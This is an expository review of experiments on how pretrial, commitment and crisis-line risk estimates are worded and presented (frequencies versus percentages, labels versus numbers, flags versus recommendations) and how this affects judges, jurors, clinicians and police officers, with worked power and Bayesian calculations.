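This matters for New York, whose form has combined a frequency with a success frame since January 2020. A judge reads, for example, that 87 out of 100 people released with the defendant's score return for all their court dates. If judges picture the people in the numerator, they would picture 87 people who come back, but if frequencies simply make risks feel larger, the frequency would counteract the success frame.

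ideas42 chose frequencies for a different reason, which is that people understand them better. Its evidence is a problem in which doctors had to work out the probability of breast cancer after a positive test. About 10% of them solved it with percentages, compared with nearly 50% with frequencies. That problem requires the doctor to combine several figures, whereas a judge who reads "87 out of 100" has nothing to calculate, so the benefit may not carry over.

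New York's results can't isolate the effect of the wording. The share of defendants whom the form recommended for release without bail or conditions rose from 34.8% to 88.4% because of a new scoring formula and new cut-offs. The designers introduced the wording alongside these changes, a new layout and a more prominent recommendation, and a change in the law limited the use of bail from the same month.

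### Tests on court actors

Zottola, Desmarais and colleagues (2023), in *Pretrial risk assessment, release recommendations, and racial bias*, tested both kinds of rewording on 246 people who work in pretrial courts, including judges, magistrates, prosecutors and pretrial staff. Each participant read one paragraph about a man charged with stealing from a pawn shop. The paragraph imitated the information available at a first hearing, which usually lasts one to five minutes.

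Two of the researchers describe the design in *When Pretrial Risk Assessment Results and Release Recommendations Don't Add Up* (2023), a Policy Research podcast transcript. The paragraph gave the risk as a percentage or a frequency, for example "10% chance" or "1 in 10 people like this person". It described either success (the man would appear in court and avoid arrest) or failure. The risk was low or high, though the paragraph didn't use those words, and the man was Black or white. Combining these four factors gave 16 versions, and about 15 participants read each one. They then chose between detention, release with conditions and release without conditions.

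Neither the format nor the frame made a significant difference to participants' recommendations. The level of risk did, but only for the white man. Participants were more likely to add conditions for him when the risk was high, while most chose conditions for the Black man whether the risk was low or high. Zottola and colleagues conclude that their findings don't support rewording risk estimates to give them more influence.

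How strong is this evidence? About 123 people read each frame, because the other factors were balanced across the two. Suppose that roughly half of them chose conditions. The difference between two such groups then has a standard error, the typical size of its chance variation, of

√(0.25 ÷ 123 + 0.25 ÷ 123) ≈ 0.064, or 6.4 percentage points.

By the usual convention, a difference counts as statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which here is 12.5 points. The chance of finding a real effect depends on its size:

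| True effect of the wording | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 12% |
| 10 points | 35% |
| 15 points | 65% |
| 18 points | 80% |
| 20 points | 88% |

Researchers commonly aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and with a sample of this size, the smallest effect that meets that standard is about 18 points. An experiment this size would be more likely to miss an effect below 12.5 points than to detect it. Having an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect would require about 390 people per frame.

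The format comparison has the same limits. It would have detected a difference as large as the Mr. Jones result (21% versus 41% choosing the cautious option) more than 90% of the time, but it would have missed an effect like the one among British psychiatrists about two-thirds of the time. The null result is therefore good evidence that format doesn't have a very large effect in this kind of case, but it provides little evidence about a moderate one. Moderate effects matter in practice, since a court that handles 10,000 defendants a year would treat 500 of them differently if the wording shifted decisions by 5 percentage points.

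The smallest effect the study could reliably detect may be larger than 18 points. If wording can influence a decision only when the number itself does, then only the half of the sample that read about the white man is informative. That half has about 62 people per frame, enough to reliably detect an effect of about 25 points or more.

Other work with court actors has also found no effect. A University of Alabama study, *Communicating violence risk: judicial decision making in involuntary civil commitments*, received responses from 403 judges, about 18% of those invited. Each judge read one of ten versions of a commitment case. Judges ruled equally strictly whether the risk was presented as a probability, a frequency or a category. Only about 80 judges read each of the five kinds of message, so this study could also have missed a moderate effect. But these judges faced the same legal question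 as the clinicians in the earlier experiments, which makes it harder to attribute the difference in results to the difference between civil commitment and bail decisions.

Rodriguez, in *Effects of Presentation of Pretrial Risk Probabilities*, presented a defendant's risk to pretrial court actors in different ways and asked them to explain their decisions. The presentation did not affect how they appraised the risk or their decisions about unconditional release.

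### Why clinicians and court actors might differ

Sample size may explain some of the conflict. If rewording typically shifts decisions by 5 to 10 points, a study of 678 psychiatrists will often find the effect and a study of 246 court actors usually won't, so the results could differ even if the two professions respond to rewording in the same way. The 20-point result would then be an overestimate, which is common for early findings that attract attention.

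Expertise may also weaken framing effects. In the basketball experiment described earlier, framing had much less effect on people who knew the sport well. A magistrate who reads risk reports every day may likewise know whether 20% is high for her court. Jefferies-Sewell found that mental health professionals were still susceptible to framing after a pilot course on decision-making, but the bias was less common among those who had known about it before the course.

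Professional experience alone does not protect against framing effects. The clinicians who kept Mr. Jones in the hospital were experienced, and in the study by Monahan and colleagues, only clinicians in forensic facilities responded to the format. If expertise helps, it is probably familiarity with the numbers or with framing, rather than with dangerous people.

A violent patient is also more disturbing to picture than a man who steals from a pawn shop and might miss a hearing. If frequencies have their effect by evoking such images, the effect should be smaller for theft, and a test on court actors that used a violent charge might turn out differently. The result from the Alabama judges counts against this explanation, because they were ruling on a risk of violence.

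The numbers used to express the frequency may also have mattered. The clinicians read "20 out of every 100", while the example that Policy Research gives from the court experiment is "1 in 10". Someone who pictures the numerator sees twenty violent men in the first and one rearrested man in the second. The jelly bean experiment suggests that this difference matters, so "10 in 100" would have been a stronger test in the court experiment.

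Other details of a case can lead people to give the estimate less weight. Court actors in the pawn shop experiment had the kind of information available at a first hearing, including the charge, and could base a recommendation on that alone. But the British psychiatrists also read a case description, and the estimate's format still affected them.

Zottola and colleagues measured recommendations, so they could have missed a change in how large the risk felt. The clinicians' decisions, for example, stayed the same even when their estimates halved. But Rodriguez measured how court actors appraised the risk and also found no effect, which makes a missed change in perception less likely.

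Finally, wording can have little effect on people who make little use of the number. When ideas42 asked a New York judge how likely a defendant's return should be to justify release without bail, the judge answered, "I have never thought about it that way." Other judges described forming a first impression from the papers and the courtroom, then looking for reasons for or against it. In the pawn shop experiment, recommendations for the Black man didn't change between low and high risk, so drawing more or less attention to "1 in 10" could hardly have changed them. A null result for wording may therefore mean that court actors read the estimate correctly in any form, or that they set it aside. Only the second suggests that a court would need to put something other than a number in the report to affect decisions.

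## Experiments that compare numbers with risk categories

Much of the research that compares numbers with risk categories concerns men convicted of sexual offenses. Twenty American states and the federal government can confine such a man indefinitely after his prison sentence if he has a mental abnormality, has trouble controlling his sexual behavior and is "likely" to offend again. Juries decide most of these cases. The laws apply to an estimated 6,500 people, according to *'He seems odd'* (2021), a study of mock jurors.

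The experts who testify often report a score on the Static-99R, a ten-item tool that predicts new sexual offenses. *Assessing the Dimensional Structure and Measurement Invariance of STABLE-2007 Scores* (2026) lists the items. Eight items are worth one point each, earlier sexual offenses add as many as three, and age at release contributes between one point (under 35) and minus three (60 or older). Totals range from −3 to 12. A 30-year-old who gets a point only for his age scores 1. If his victim was a stranger, he scores 3, because "unrelated" and "stranger" are separate items. Four earlier sentencing dates, a past conviction for non-sexual violence and a conviction for a noncontact offense such as exposure would raise his score to 6. The tool is moderately accurate. In a random pair of one man who reoffended and one who didn't, the reoffender has the higher score about 69% of the time.

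### One score in three formats

Varela, Boccaccini and colleagues (2014), whose experiment Palo Alto University summarizes in *Communication Format Influences Perceptions of Offender Risk*, recruited 211 people who had reported for jury duty. Each read a tutorial on the Static-99R and a description of an offender, Mr. Donaldson, who had a score of either 1 or 6. The document expressed the score in one of three formats:

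| Format | Score of 1 | Score of 6 | Gap in rated risk between the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | "Low" risk | "High" risk | Significant |
| Relative risk | Three-fourths the rate of the typical sex offender | 2.91 times the rate of the typical sex offender | Small, not significant |
| Recidivism rate | 9.4% rearrested for a sexual offense within five years | 31.2% rearrested for a sexual offense within five years | Almost none |

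Only the category led people to give clearly different risk ratings at scores of 1 and 6. The formats differed most at a score of 6, where people who read "high" rated Donaldson as riskier than people who read "31.2%" did. The gap was 0.68 standard deviations, which means the average person who read "high" would give a higher rating than about 75% of those who read "31.2%". At a score of 1, people who read "low" gave the lowest ratings, but the difference was not significant.

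With about 35 people per version, the margin of error on each comparison is nearly half a standard deviation, so the experiment may have missed a modest effect of the rates. But the difference between formats was significant, so the label separated the scores better than the numbers did.

Varela and colleagues suggest that people's prior beliefs explain why a threefold difference in the rate had so little effect. In surveys, 75% to 80% of laypeople expect sexual offenders to reoffend, whereas a large review of the research found a rate of about 11.5%. In this experiment, 95% of participants thought Donaldson would commit another sexual offense within five years. Participants with that expectation may have found both 9.4% and 31.2% implausibly low.

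Some participants may also have had trouble with the numbers. Almost 80% of those who read that Donaldson's rate was three-fourths of the typical offender's then said he was more likely than other offenders to reoffend. They didn't need to know the typical rate to answer correctly, because they had just read how his rate compared with it.

A label that helps people tell two scores apart doesn't necessarily give them an accurate view of either risk. Since most people overestimate sexual reoffending, the lower ratings from those who read "31.2%" may have been more accurate than the ratings from those who read "high". *‘He seems odd’* interprets the result this way, and its own experiment suggests that statistical information can influence jurors. In that experiment, 427 online participants read about an offender who was either a bank manager and church organist or a janitor whose neighbor found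 him "odd". None of these details predicts reoffending, but participants thought the janitor more likely to reoffend. After they read Static-99R results that indicated a moderate risk, the difference was no longer significant. However, 23% of participants still gave estimates so far above the median that the researchers' planned rule would have treated them as outliers. Statistical results may lower most jurors' estimates but have little effect on a large minority.

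### Former jurors and a "medium" risk

In *Communicating violence risk during testimony* (2019), Batastini, Vitacco and colleagues tested 155 people who had served on criminal juries. The participants heard recorded testimony from an expert who had assessed a defendant with the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, a statistical tool that estimates the risk of violence over seven and ten years. *Fairness, objectivity, and probability*, from Palo Alto University, describes six versions of the testimony. In four of them, the expert gave only a category ("medium risk"), only a list of the interventions the defendant needed, only a percentage, or all three. The fifth version added a bar chart and a medical example to the percentage, and the sixth added them to all three.

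People who heard only the category or only the interventions greatly overestimated the defendant's risk. Those who heard a percentage, alone or in combination, gave estimates close to the expert's, and the chart and the example made no difference.

Part of this result is unsurprising, because someone who has just heard a percentage can repeat it when asked for one. The format no longer mattered when participants had to predict violence over a period the expert hadn't mentioned. But repetition doesn't explain the whole result, since people who had heard a percentage also placed the defendant in lower risk categories.

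The groups made similar decisions about sentencing and release. As with the clinicians whose estimates halved on a different answer scale, the stated risk changed greatly but what people would do did not detectably change. The evidence on decisions is weak, though, because each version had only about 26 listeners. Comparing two groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, and the effect of Varela's label was smaller than that. Batastini and colleagues also suspect that the seriousness of the crime outweighed everything else.

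### Verdicts in simulated commitment hearings

The choice between labels and numbers affected decisions in a simulated commitment hearing. Krauss, Cook and Klapatch (2018), in *Risk assessment communication difficulties*, gave mock jurors testimony based on the Static-99R that described one of four risk levels in either words or numbers. Jurors who heard words voted for commitment more often when the risk was higher, but verdicts had no relationship to the risk when it was given in numbers. Participants generally overestimated reoffending, especially when the expert used a label for a higher risk. They also seem to have reduced the four levels to two, "low" and "high".

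Jurors who make the same decision whether the percentage is low or high may simply have a very low threshold for commitment. In *How Likely Is "Likely To Reoffend" in Sex Offender Civil Commitment Trials?* (2014), Knighton, Murrie and colleagues surveyed 153 jurors from 14 real hearings after they had reached a verdict. 82% considered a man with a 15% chance of reoffending "likely" to reoffend, and 54% said the same of a 1% chance. Under the decision rule described earlier, a juror with a 1% threshold for commitment treats a mistaken release as 99 times as bad as a mistaken commitment. That juror would commit Donaldson at both 9.4% and 31.2% without being inconsistent.

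The jurors might have adjusted their definition of "likely" to fit the verdict they had just given. That would explain why those who had heard lower risk estimates at trial were more likely to accept a low threshold. State law often leaves jurors free to do this. The highest court in Massachusetts refused to attach a number to "likely", and Texas courts hadn't defined the word at the time of the survey, but Iowa defines it as more likely than not. Donaldson's 31.2% appears to fall short of Iowa's standard, although that standard sets no five-year limit and some offenses never lead to an arrest.

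A very low threshold for commitment could explain why numbers don't affect verdicts, but not why labels do. The label "low" may suggest that an expert considers the risk tolerable, and a juror who would commit someone at a 1% risk might then reconsider. Varela and colleagues raise a similar concern that experts who use categories may implicitly recommend a course of action instead of only supplying facts. If so, Krauss and colleagues' result may have less to do with how well jurors understood the risk than with the advice they inferred from the label.

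### What "high" can mean

The same label can stand for different risks partly because a tool's developers can move the cut-offs. When Varela and colleagues ran their experiment, a Static-99R score of 1 meant "low" risk. Under the tool's later categories, the same score is "average". *Consistency and Construct Validity of the Five-Level System for Risk Communication* (Hogan and Olver, 2021) reports that such a change moved 45% of the people in a study at one outpatient clinic from the lowest of five categories to the middle one. Probation officers had referred many of these people to the clinic for help in deciding on treatment and supervision, so the new label could have affected those decisions even though the person's score hadn't changed.

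Different tools can also put the same person in different categories. Blais, Babchishin and Hanson (2021), in *Improving Our Risk Communication*, cite a study that ranked 468 men on five tools for predicting sexual reoffending. Fewer than 5% of the men came out as high risk on all five or low risk on all five. In another sample, pairs of tools put a person in the same category 23% to 71% of the time.

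Readers also interpret risk categories differently. Scurich (2018), in *The case against categorical risk estimates*, reports that there is no consensus about what level of risk counts as "high". People's guesses can also be far from the real rates. In *What Risk Assessment Validation Tells Us about Pretrial Failures*, Smith reports an informal poll of people involved in North Carolina's justice system about the six levels of a pretrial tool. Most guessed that about 20% of defendants at level 6, the highest, come to court as required, and that 50% do at level 1. In Mecklenburg County, which uses the PSA, the actual figures were 61% and 87%. A judge with the same beliefs who read only "level 6" would think the risk of a missed hearing was about twice as high as it is.

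The gap between label and rate is often widest for rare outcomes. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) works through the case of a "high violence risk" flag when 3% of defendants would commit a violent offense. It assumes that the flag is four times as common among those defendants as among the rest. Take 1,000 defendants, 30 of whom would be violent. If the tool flags 60% of the 30 and 15% of the other 970, it flags 18 people who would be violent and about 146 who would not. The share of correct flags is

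18 ÷ (18 + 146) ≈ 11%, or one in nine.

Varela and colleagues' experiment with the Static-99R paired "high" risk with a rate of 31.2%, which came from an unusually high-risk group of offenders. In routine samples, which the tool's workbook recommends for most evaluations, 14.7% of men with a score of 6 commit a new sexual offense within five years, compared with 3.8% of men with a score of 1. Only 4% of offenders score above 6, so "high" fairly describes a man with a score of 6 relative to other sexual offenders, but about 85% of men with that score have no recorded sexual reoffense in five years.

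### The case for reporting probabilities

One response is to drop the labels, as Sivak, Forsman and colleagues (2026) propose in *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health* for FoVOx2, a tool they developed in Sweden to estimate the risk of a violent offense after a patient's discharge from court-ordered psychiatric care. They accept that "low", "medium" and "high" can be convenient, but argue that these categories hide differences in risk and mean different things to different readers. In their view, a percentage gives clinicians and courts a common reference point without imposing an arbitrary threshold.

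Their data show how much information a risk band could leave out. FoVOx2 gave only 46% of the patients who went on to commit a violent offense a two-year risk of 20% or higher. If a hospital had labeled everyone below 20% "low risk", more than half of these patients would have had that label. This doesn't mean the tool failed, because many patients have a modest risk and together they account for many offenses.

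Scurich also objects in principle that an expert who calls a risk "high" implicitly makes the value judgment behind the cut-off, which belongs to the jury. To address this concern, *Proving the Future in Criminal Cases* (Slobogin, 2025) proposes a rule of evidence that would bar experts from using "high", "medium" or "low" unless research tied the words to probabilities or the words referred to an identifiable standard. An expert with a statistical tool would instead report the percentage of a group with the defendant's characteristics that commits a given type of offense within a stated period and without stated interventions.

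Some experts use structured checklists that don't produce a probability. Slobogin would let these experts describe only the conditions that raise or lower the person's risk. Their testimony would resemble the interventions-only testimony in Batastini and colleagues' experiment, which led former jurors to severely overestimate the risk. Experts who testify this way may be more honest about what they know, but jurors could still estimate the risk less accurately.

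An expert who reports a percentage also has to choose a comparison group. The same score of 6 can be reported as 14.7% or 31.2% depending on that choice, and a juror who hears only one figure can't tell that another expert could have reported the other. Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues (2015), in *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases*, surveyed 109 experts and found that those who usually worked for the defense were more likely to favor the routine samples, which have lower rates.

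A percentage is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that among people with an estimate of 20%, about 20% have the outcome. Sivak and colleagues tested the original FoVOx on 767 patients discharged after it was developed. It slightly overestimated the highest risks at one year and slightly underestimated risk at two years. FoVOx2 was well calibrated in the data used to build it, but it hasn't been tested in the same way on new patients.

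### The case for standardized categories

Other researchers would keep categories but give them fixed meanings. Blais and colleagues point out that practitioners and decision-makers overwhelmingly prefer words such as "high", so a common definition would improve on what they already use. People with similar risks could then get similar treatment and supervision, whichever tool an agency used.

The best-developed proposal comes from the Justice Center of the Council of State Governments, a body that serves American state officials. Its five levels combine a rate of reoffending of any kind with a description of the person's "criminogenic needs", which are problems linked to crime, such as substance abuse, that treatment might change:

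| Level | Expected to reoffend within two years | Typical person |
|---|---|---|
| I | Under 5% | Generally law-abiding, with about the same risk as the public |
| II | 5–30% | One or two needs |
| III | 30–49% | Several needs; the average case |
| IV | 50–84% | Many severe needs |
| V | 85% or more | Most of the major needs, long-standing |

Each level also comes with advice. In an example from Blais and colleagues, the advice for Level III is close monitoring and 100 to 200 hours of treatment.

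When researchers applied the system to sexual offenses, no group of offenders had a rate near 85%, so the developers of the Static-99R's levels dropped Level V and split Level IV in two. They also built Level III around the median score instead of a rate of 30% to 49%. As a result, a man with a score of 1 is at Level III with a five-year rate of 3.8% in routine samples, which would put him at Level I in the original table. His rate counts only sexual offenses, while the original table's rates count any offense. But a judge who has learned from ordinary cases that Level III means "30% to 49%" could overestimate this man's risk of a sexual offense roughly tenfold.

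Tests of whether different tools assign the same level have had mixed results. Blais and colleagues report that the Static-99R agreed with a closely related tool, the Static-2002R, more often under the new levels than under the old labels. In a harder test, Hogan and Olver compared the Static-99R, which relies mostly on a man's record, with the part of the Violence Risk Scale–Sexual Offense Version that measures treatable needs. The two tools assigned the same level to 35.2% of 1,404 men. Chance alone would produce agreement for about 26%, given how many men each tool placed at each level. The levels were at least two apart for 18% of the men, so scores that fell just either side of a cut-off can't explain most of the larger disagreements. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27.

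This undermines the claim that a risk level means the same thing whichever tool produces it, but it is a weak argument for percentages. Two tools that measure different things will often disagree in any format, and percentages would only show how much they disagree.

The descriptions attached to the levels also fit poorly in Hogan and Olver's data. Men at Level III on the Static-99R had anywhere from about one to all 17 of the treatment needs that the other tool measures, yet the system gives them all the same description. Blais and colleagues found a better fit with the BARR-2002R, a tool for predicting any kind of reoffending by men with a history of sexual crime. The men at Levels II to IV mostly matched their descriptions, but those at Level I had more needs than expected.

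### Whether either remedy improves decisions

None of these studies shows that the presentation of risk estimates affects whether decision-makers accept or act on them. Sivak and colleagues evaluated the accuracy of FoVOx2's predictions and called for research on whether and how the tool can help people make decisions. The tests of the five-level system compared tools with each other and levels with their descriptions, but did not involve decisions by judges or jurors. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* proposes printing "correct approximately 1 in 9 times" beside a high-risk flag, but does not test how courts would respond.

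The experiments with jurors come closer, but they didn't measure whether the decisions were good. Krauss and colleagues found that verdicts followed the risk level when the expert used labels, but if the labels also made jurors overestimate the risk, some of the extra commitments may have been mistakes by the jurors' own standards. To find out, researchers would need cases with known outcomes, or at least each juror's threshold and estimate of the risk, to check whether the verdict matched. The loan experiment described earlier, in which a well-placed cut-off helped, had known outcomes, but nobody disputed where the cut-off should be.

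Batastini and colleagues recommend testimony that combines a percentage, a category and a plan for managing the risk, because former jurors who heard only the category or the plan overestimated the danger, while those who heard all three didn't. The combination hasn't been shown to change a verdict, and the expert still has to decide which risks to call "high".

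## Experiments that compare describing a risk with recommending an action

A label such as "high risk" may affect decisions partly because people read it as advice. Researchers can test how much advice matters by giving some people descriptive output, which only reports a risk, and others prescriptive output, which recommends an action.

### Flags and recommendations on a crisis line

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 438 clinicians from hospitals in the United States and Canada and 516 non-experts. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line about a man in a mental health emergency, then chose whether to send medical help or the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied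 whether the summaries described the man as white or African-American and whether they mentioned that he was Muslim.

A baseline group of 102 clinicians and 108 non-experts decided without advice. Everyone else received advice from one of two versions of a language model. One version was equally likely to suggest calling the police for men of any race or religion, while the other was much more likely to suggest it for African-American or Muslim men. Some participants received the advice as a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help"). Others saw a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"), or no flag if the model would have suggested medical help. Combining the two versions with the two styles of advice gave four groups, each with 79 to 90 clinicians and 94 to 114 non-experts.

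In the baseline group, neither clinicians nor non-experts treated African-American or Muslim men significantly differently from others. With biased recommendations, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary didn't mention. For non-experts, the ratios were 1.55 and 1.72. With biased flags, none of these ratios differed significantly from 1.

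Adam and colleagues also estimated how much a suggestion to call the police raised the odds that participants would do so:

| Advice | Clinicians | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation, unbiased model | 2.74 | 2.87 |
| Recommendation, biased model | 2.82 | 3.82 |
| Flag, unbiased model | 1.57 | 1.18 (not significant) |
| Flag, biased model | 0.87 (not significant) | 0.99 (not significant) |

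For a clinician who would otherwise have a 50% chance of calling the police, an odds ratio of 2.74 means a 73% chance, and a ratio of 1.57 means a 61% chance.

Recommendations clearly influenced participants more than flags did, but the reason is less certain. The instructions already linked violence to the police, so a recommendation to call the police added little information beyond what a flag gave. The incentive model's penalty for defying advice is also an unlikely explanation, unless the penalty was psychological, because participants had no superior or newspaper to fear. Adam's explanation, in MIT EECS's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*, is that an instruction leaves little room for doubt, while a flag lets people interpret the situation for themselves. A simpler possibility is that participants who saw no flag didn't realize that the model was suggesting medical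 help, since flags appeared on only some calls while recommendations appeared on every call.

The experiment also didn't compare numerical risk estimates with recommendations, because nobody saw a probability. Its flag was binary, much like the PSA's violence flag.

### Did people use the flags or ignore them?

Adam and colleagues conclude that flags allowed participants to keep their original, unbiased judgment. The non-experts didn't significantly follow either model's flags, so it is just as accurate to say that they ignored them.

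The clinicians followed the unbiased model's flags but not the biased model's. Descriptive advice would let clinicians benefit from good flags without being misled by biased ones if they could tell the two apart, but these clinicians had little chance to learn which model they had. Each saw only one model's advice, on eight calls, and MIT EECS notes that participants didn't know the advice could be biased. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model flagged so many calls that clinicians found it unreasonable. The difference could also be due to chance. Based on the published confidence intervals, the clinicians' response to unbiased flags was 1.8 times their response to biased ones, with a 95% interval from about 1.0 (no difference) to 3.3.

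Whether people use flags selectively or just ignore them matters most when the algorithm is right. Suppose a person and an algorithm disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases, and the person would switch in 25 of them if given a recommendation but in only 5 if given a flag. Suppose also that people are no more likely to switch when the algorithm is right than when it is wrong.

| Tool is right in | Net gain in correct decisions from recommendations | Net gain from flags |
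|---|---|---|
| 80 of the 100 cases | 20 − 5 = 15 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| 40 of the 100 cases | 10 − 15 = −5 | 2 − 3 = −1 |

In this example, flags reduce the harm from a bad tool and the benefit from a good one by the same proportion. They are the better choice for a good tool only if people can tell when it is wrong. Adam and colleagues measured bias but not whether each call needed the police, so we can't tell from their results how many good decisions the flags prevented.

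Recommendations did better in medical experiments that scored decisions as right or wrong. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), experts in emergency care made more accurate diagnoses when an AI system gave them both a summary of the information and a recommendation than when they had no AI support. The summary alone made no significant difference. Experts often looked at a case again when the recommendation conflicted with their first impression.

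*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compared recommending a treatment with listing options to avoid. Physicians chose the best treatment in 56.3% of cases with the recommendation and 42.9% with the list, but neither group differed significantly from physicians without advice. Those given the recommendation did better than they would have by always following it, so they weren't simply obeying it. A list of options to avoid is also advice about what to do, though less specific.

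### Advice that confirms what people already think

People who are free to reject advice may accept it mainly when it supports their own view. *'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested this with 124 Dutch police officers, who completed 294 hypothetical cases in total. In each case, offenders were fleeing a burglary, a cash-machine robbery or a stabbing, and the officer chose between two positions from which to help seal off the area. A mock AI system recommended one of them.

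In earlier interviews, police officers had described where they expected such offenders to go. Cash-machine robbers, for example, usually escape by highway in fast cars. The AI recommended either the expected place or the other one, and gave either a one-sentence explanation or none. Officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7. Average trust was about 5.3 when the recommendation matched the expected place, with or without an explanation. When it didn't match, average trust was 4.7 without an explanation and 5.0 with one. Matching had a significant effect on trust, but explanations did not.

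Selten and colleagues conclude that officers trust and follow advice that confirms their professional judgment, but their evidence about following is indirect. They tested whether officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it, not whether officers more often followed recommendations that matched their judgment. The link between trust and following advice was also modest. In their regression, the difference in trust between matching and conflicting advice corresponds to a difference of about two percentage points in how often officers followed the advice.

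Lower trust in conflicting advice isn't necessarily a bias. Suppose an officer is 80% sure that the robbers took the highway, and the AI is right 70% of the time. If the AI also picks the highway, the chance that it is right is

(0.8 × 0.7) ÷ (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 90%.

If it picks the other place, the chance is

(0.2 × 0.7) ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 37%.

The officer should trust the matching recommendation far more and reject the conflicting one. Confirmation bias would mean discounting conflicting advice more than this. To detect it, researchers would need to know how sure the officer was and how accurate the tool is.

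Scurich and Krauss (2013), in *The Effect of Adjusted Actuarial Risk Assessment on Mock-Jurors’ Decisions*, found a similar pattern among 362 online mock jurors. Participants read about a man nearing the end of a prison sentence for molesting his daughter and stepdaughter, and voted on whether to commit him. A psychologist rated the man's risk as low or high using the Static-99 (the predecessor of the Static-99R), clinical judgment, or both. Some participants read no assessment.

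After voting, participants answered ten questions about how accurate, scientific and persuasive the assessment was. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated the statistical assessment 8.5 on average when it indicated high risk and 6.4 when it indicated low risk, although the psychologist had used the same method in both cases. The gap was significant among people who had voted to commit the man, but not among the 41 who had voted to release him.

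Scurich and Krauss attribute this to motivated reasoning, the tendency to credit evidence that supports a conclusion one already prefers. But participants' views of the assessment may also have influenced their verdicts. Someone who read "low risk" and still voted for commitment probably found the assessment unconvincing before voting. The overall gap between 8.5 and 6.4 doesn't have this problem, because participants were randomly assigned the result they read. Even so, a participant who already thought the man dangerous had some reason to doubt an assessment that rated him low risk, just as the officer had reason to doubt the AI.

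The verdicts are harder to explain this way. When the Static-99 indicated low risk and the psychologist agreed, 59% of participants voted for commitment. When he declared the risk high, 85% did, even though he had considered the same ten facts and gave no reason for disagreeing. When the Static-99 indicated high risk, his disagreement had little effect, with 88% voting for commitment compared with 92% when he agreed. An unexplained opinion should carry about the same weight whether it raises or lowers the estimated risk, unless people more readily accept the opinion they expected.

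### Whether a percentage changes how people weigh risk

*Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper on AI decision support, argues that purely descriptive tools, such as a report that gives only a percentage, can favor some goals over others even though they seem to leave the decision to the reader. A risk tool, for example, gives a judge the risk of rearrest but no information about what the defendant would lose in jail. Under the decision rule described earlier, such a tool should change the judge's estimate of the risk but not her threshold for detention.

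In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) ran an experiment with 2,140 members of the public recruited online. About half considered whether to detain defendants before trial, and the rest whether to approve government loans for home improvements. Some saw a tool's estimate of the risk, rounded to the nearest 10%, with no recommendation.

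To separate beliefs from values, the researchers needed to know how risky participants thought each defendant or applicant was. Asking the participants who made decisions would have drawn their attention to risk, so a quarter of participants only estimated risks and the rest only made decisions. The researchers used the average estimate for each defendant or applicant as the "perceived risk".

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
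|---|---|---|
| Defendants: average perceived risk | 40.6% | 38.9% |
| Defendants: detained | 44.5% | 42.1% |
| Loan applicants: average perceived risk | 38.5% | 24.3% |
| Loan applicants: rejected | 22.1% | 23.1% |

In the loan experiment, the tool made applicants seem much safer, but participants rejected about as many of them. At a perceived risk of 30%, the chance of rejection was 8.7% without the tool and 18.8% with it. Green and Chen conclude that the tool made people more averse to risk. In their simulations, the rejection rate would have fallen to 14.9% if the tool had changed only perceived risk.

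For defendants, the tool made detention depend more strongly on perceived risk. It lowered the chance of detention by 6.3 percentage points at a perceived risk of 30% and raised it by 8.7 points at 60%. In the simulations, this shift reduced detention for both Black and white defendants, but more for the latter, so the racial gap in detention widened from 5.6 to 7.5 points.

These findings depend on one group's estimates reflecting another group's beliefs. The people who estimated loan risks saw the tool's low figures and earned a bonus for accuracy, so they had good reason to lower their own estimates. But those who made the loan decisions may not have thought the applicants were any safer. Like the answer scale that halved clinicians' estimates in Slovic and Monahan's experiments, the tool may have changed the numbers people wrote down more than their tolerance for risk.

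People who see the same percentage probably agree more closely about a defendant's risk, which could also explain the pretrial result. The group average would be closer to each person's own estimate, so it would predict decisions more strongly even if nobody gave risk more weight. Green and Chen rule out a related explanation, that the tool made people more confident in their estimates.

Participants who saw the tool expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who didn't, so if it did change their values, they didn't notice.

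### Why agreement isn't evidence of influence

Agreement with an assessment can be a misleading measure of its influence. In Scurich and Krauss's experiment, participants agreed less often with low-risk assessments than with high-risk ones, but the low-risk assessments changed far more votes. When the Static-99 and the psychologist both indicated high risk, 92% of participants voted for commitment, compared with 89% of those who read no assessment. When both indicated low risk, 41% voted for release, compared with 11% of those who read no assessment.

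A simple formula shows the problem. Suppose a judge follows a tool's recommendation in a share *r* of cases and otherwise decides as she would have without it. If her unaided decisions match the recommendation in a share *m* of cases, then

agreement = r + (1 − r) × m.

Suppose a judge agrees with the tool 80% of the time. If she would have agreed 75% of the time anyway, the tool determines 20% of her decisions but changes only 5%, because the other 15% would have matched it anyway. If she would have agreed 50% of the time, it determines 60% and changes 30%. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) makes the same point in a more general model, in which a judge's responsiveness to a tool is only a lower bound on how often the judge and the tool agree.

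The Dutch police experiment shows that it is hard to tell how advice affects decisions without knowing what people would have chosen unaided. The published regression implies that officers chose the recommended place in about 58% of cases. The AI recommended the expected place in 45% of cases, so officers who ignored it and always went to the expected place would have agreed with it that often. The advice therefore probably changed some choices, but it could have done so by reassuring officers who were unsure or by overriding their judgment. Selten and colleagues had asked some officers to choose without advice, which could have helped to settle the question, but they dropped this group from the analysis because it didn't bear on their hypotheses.

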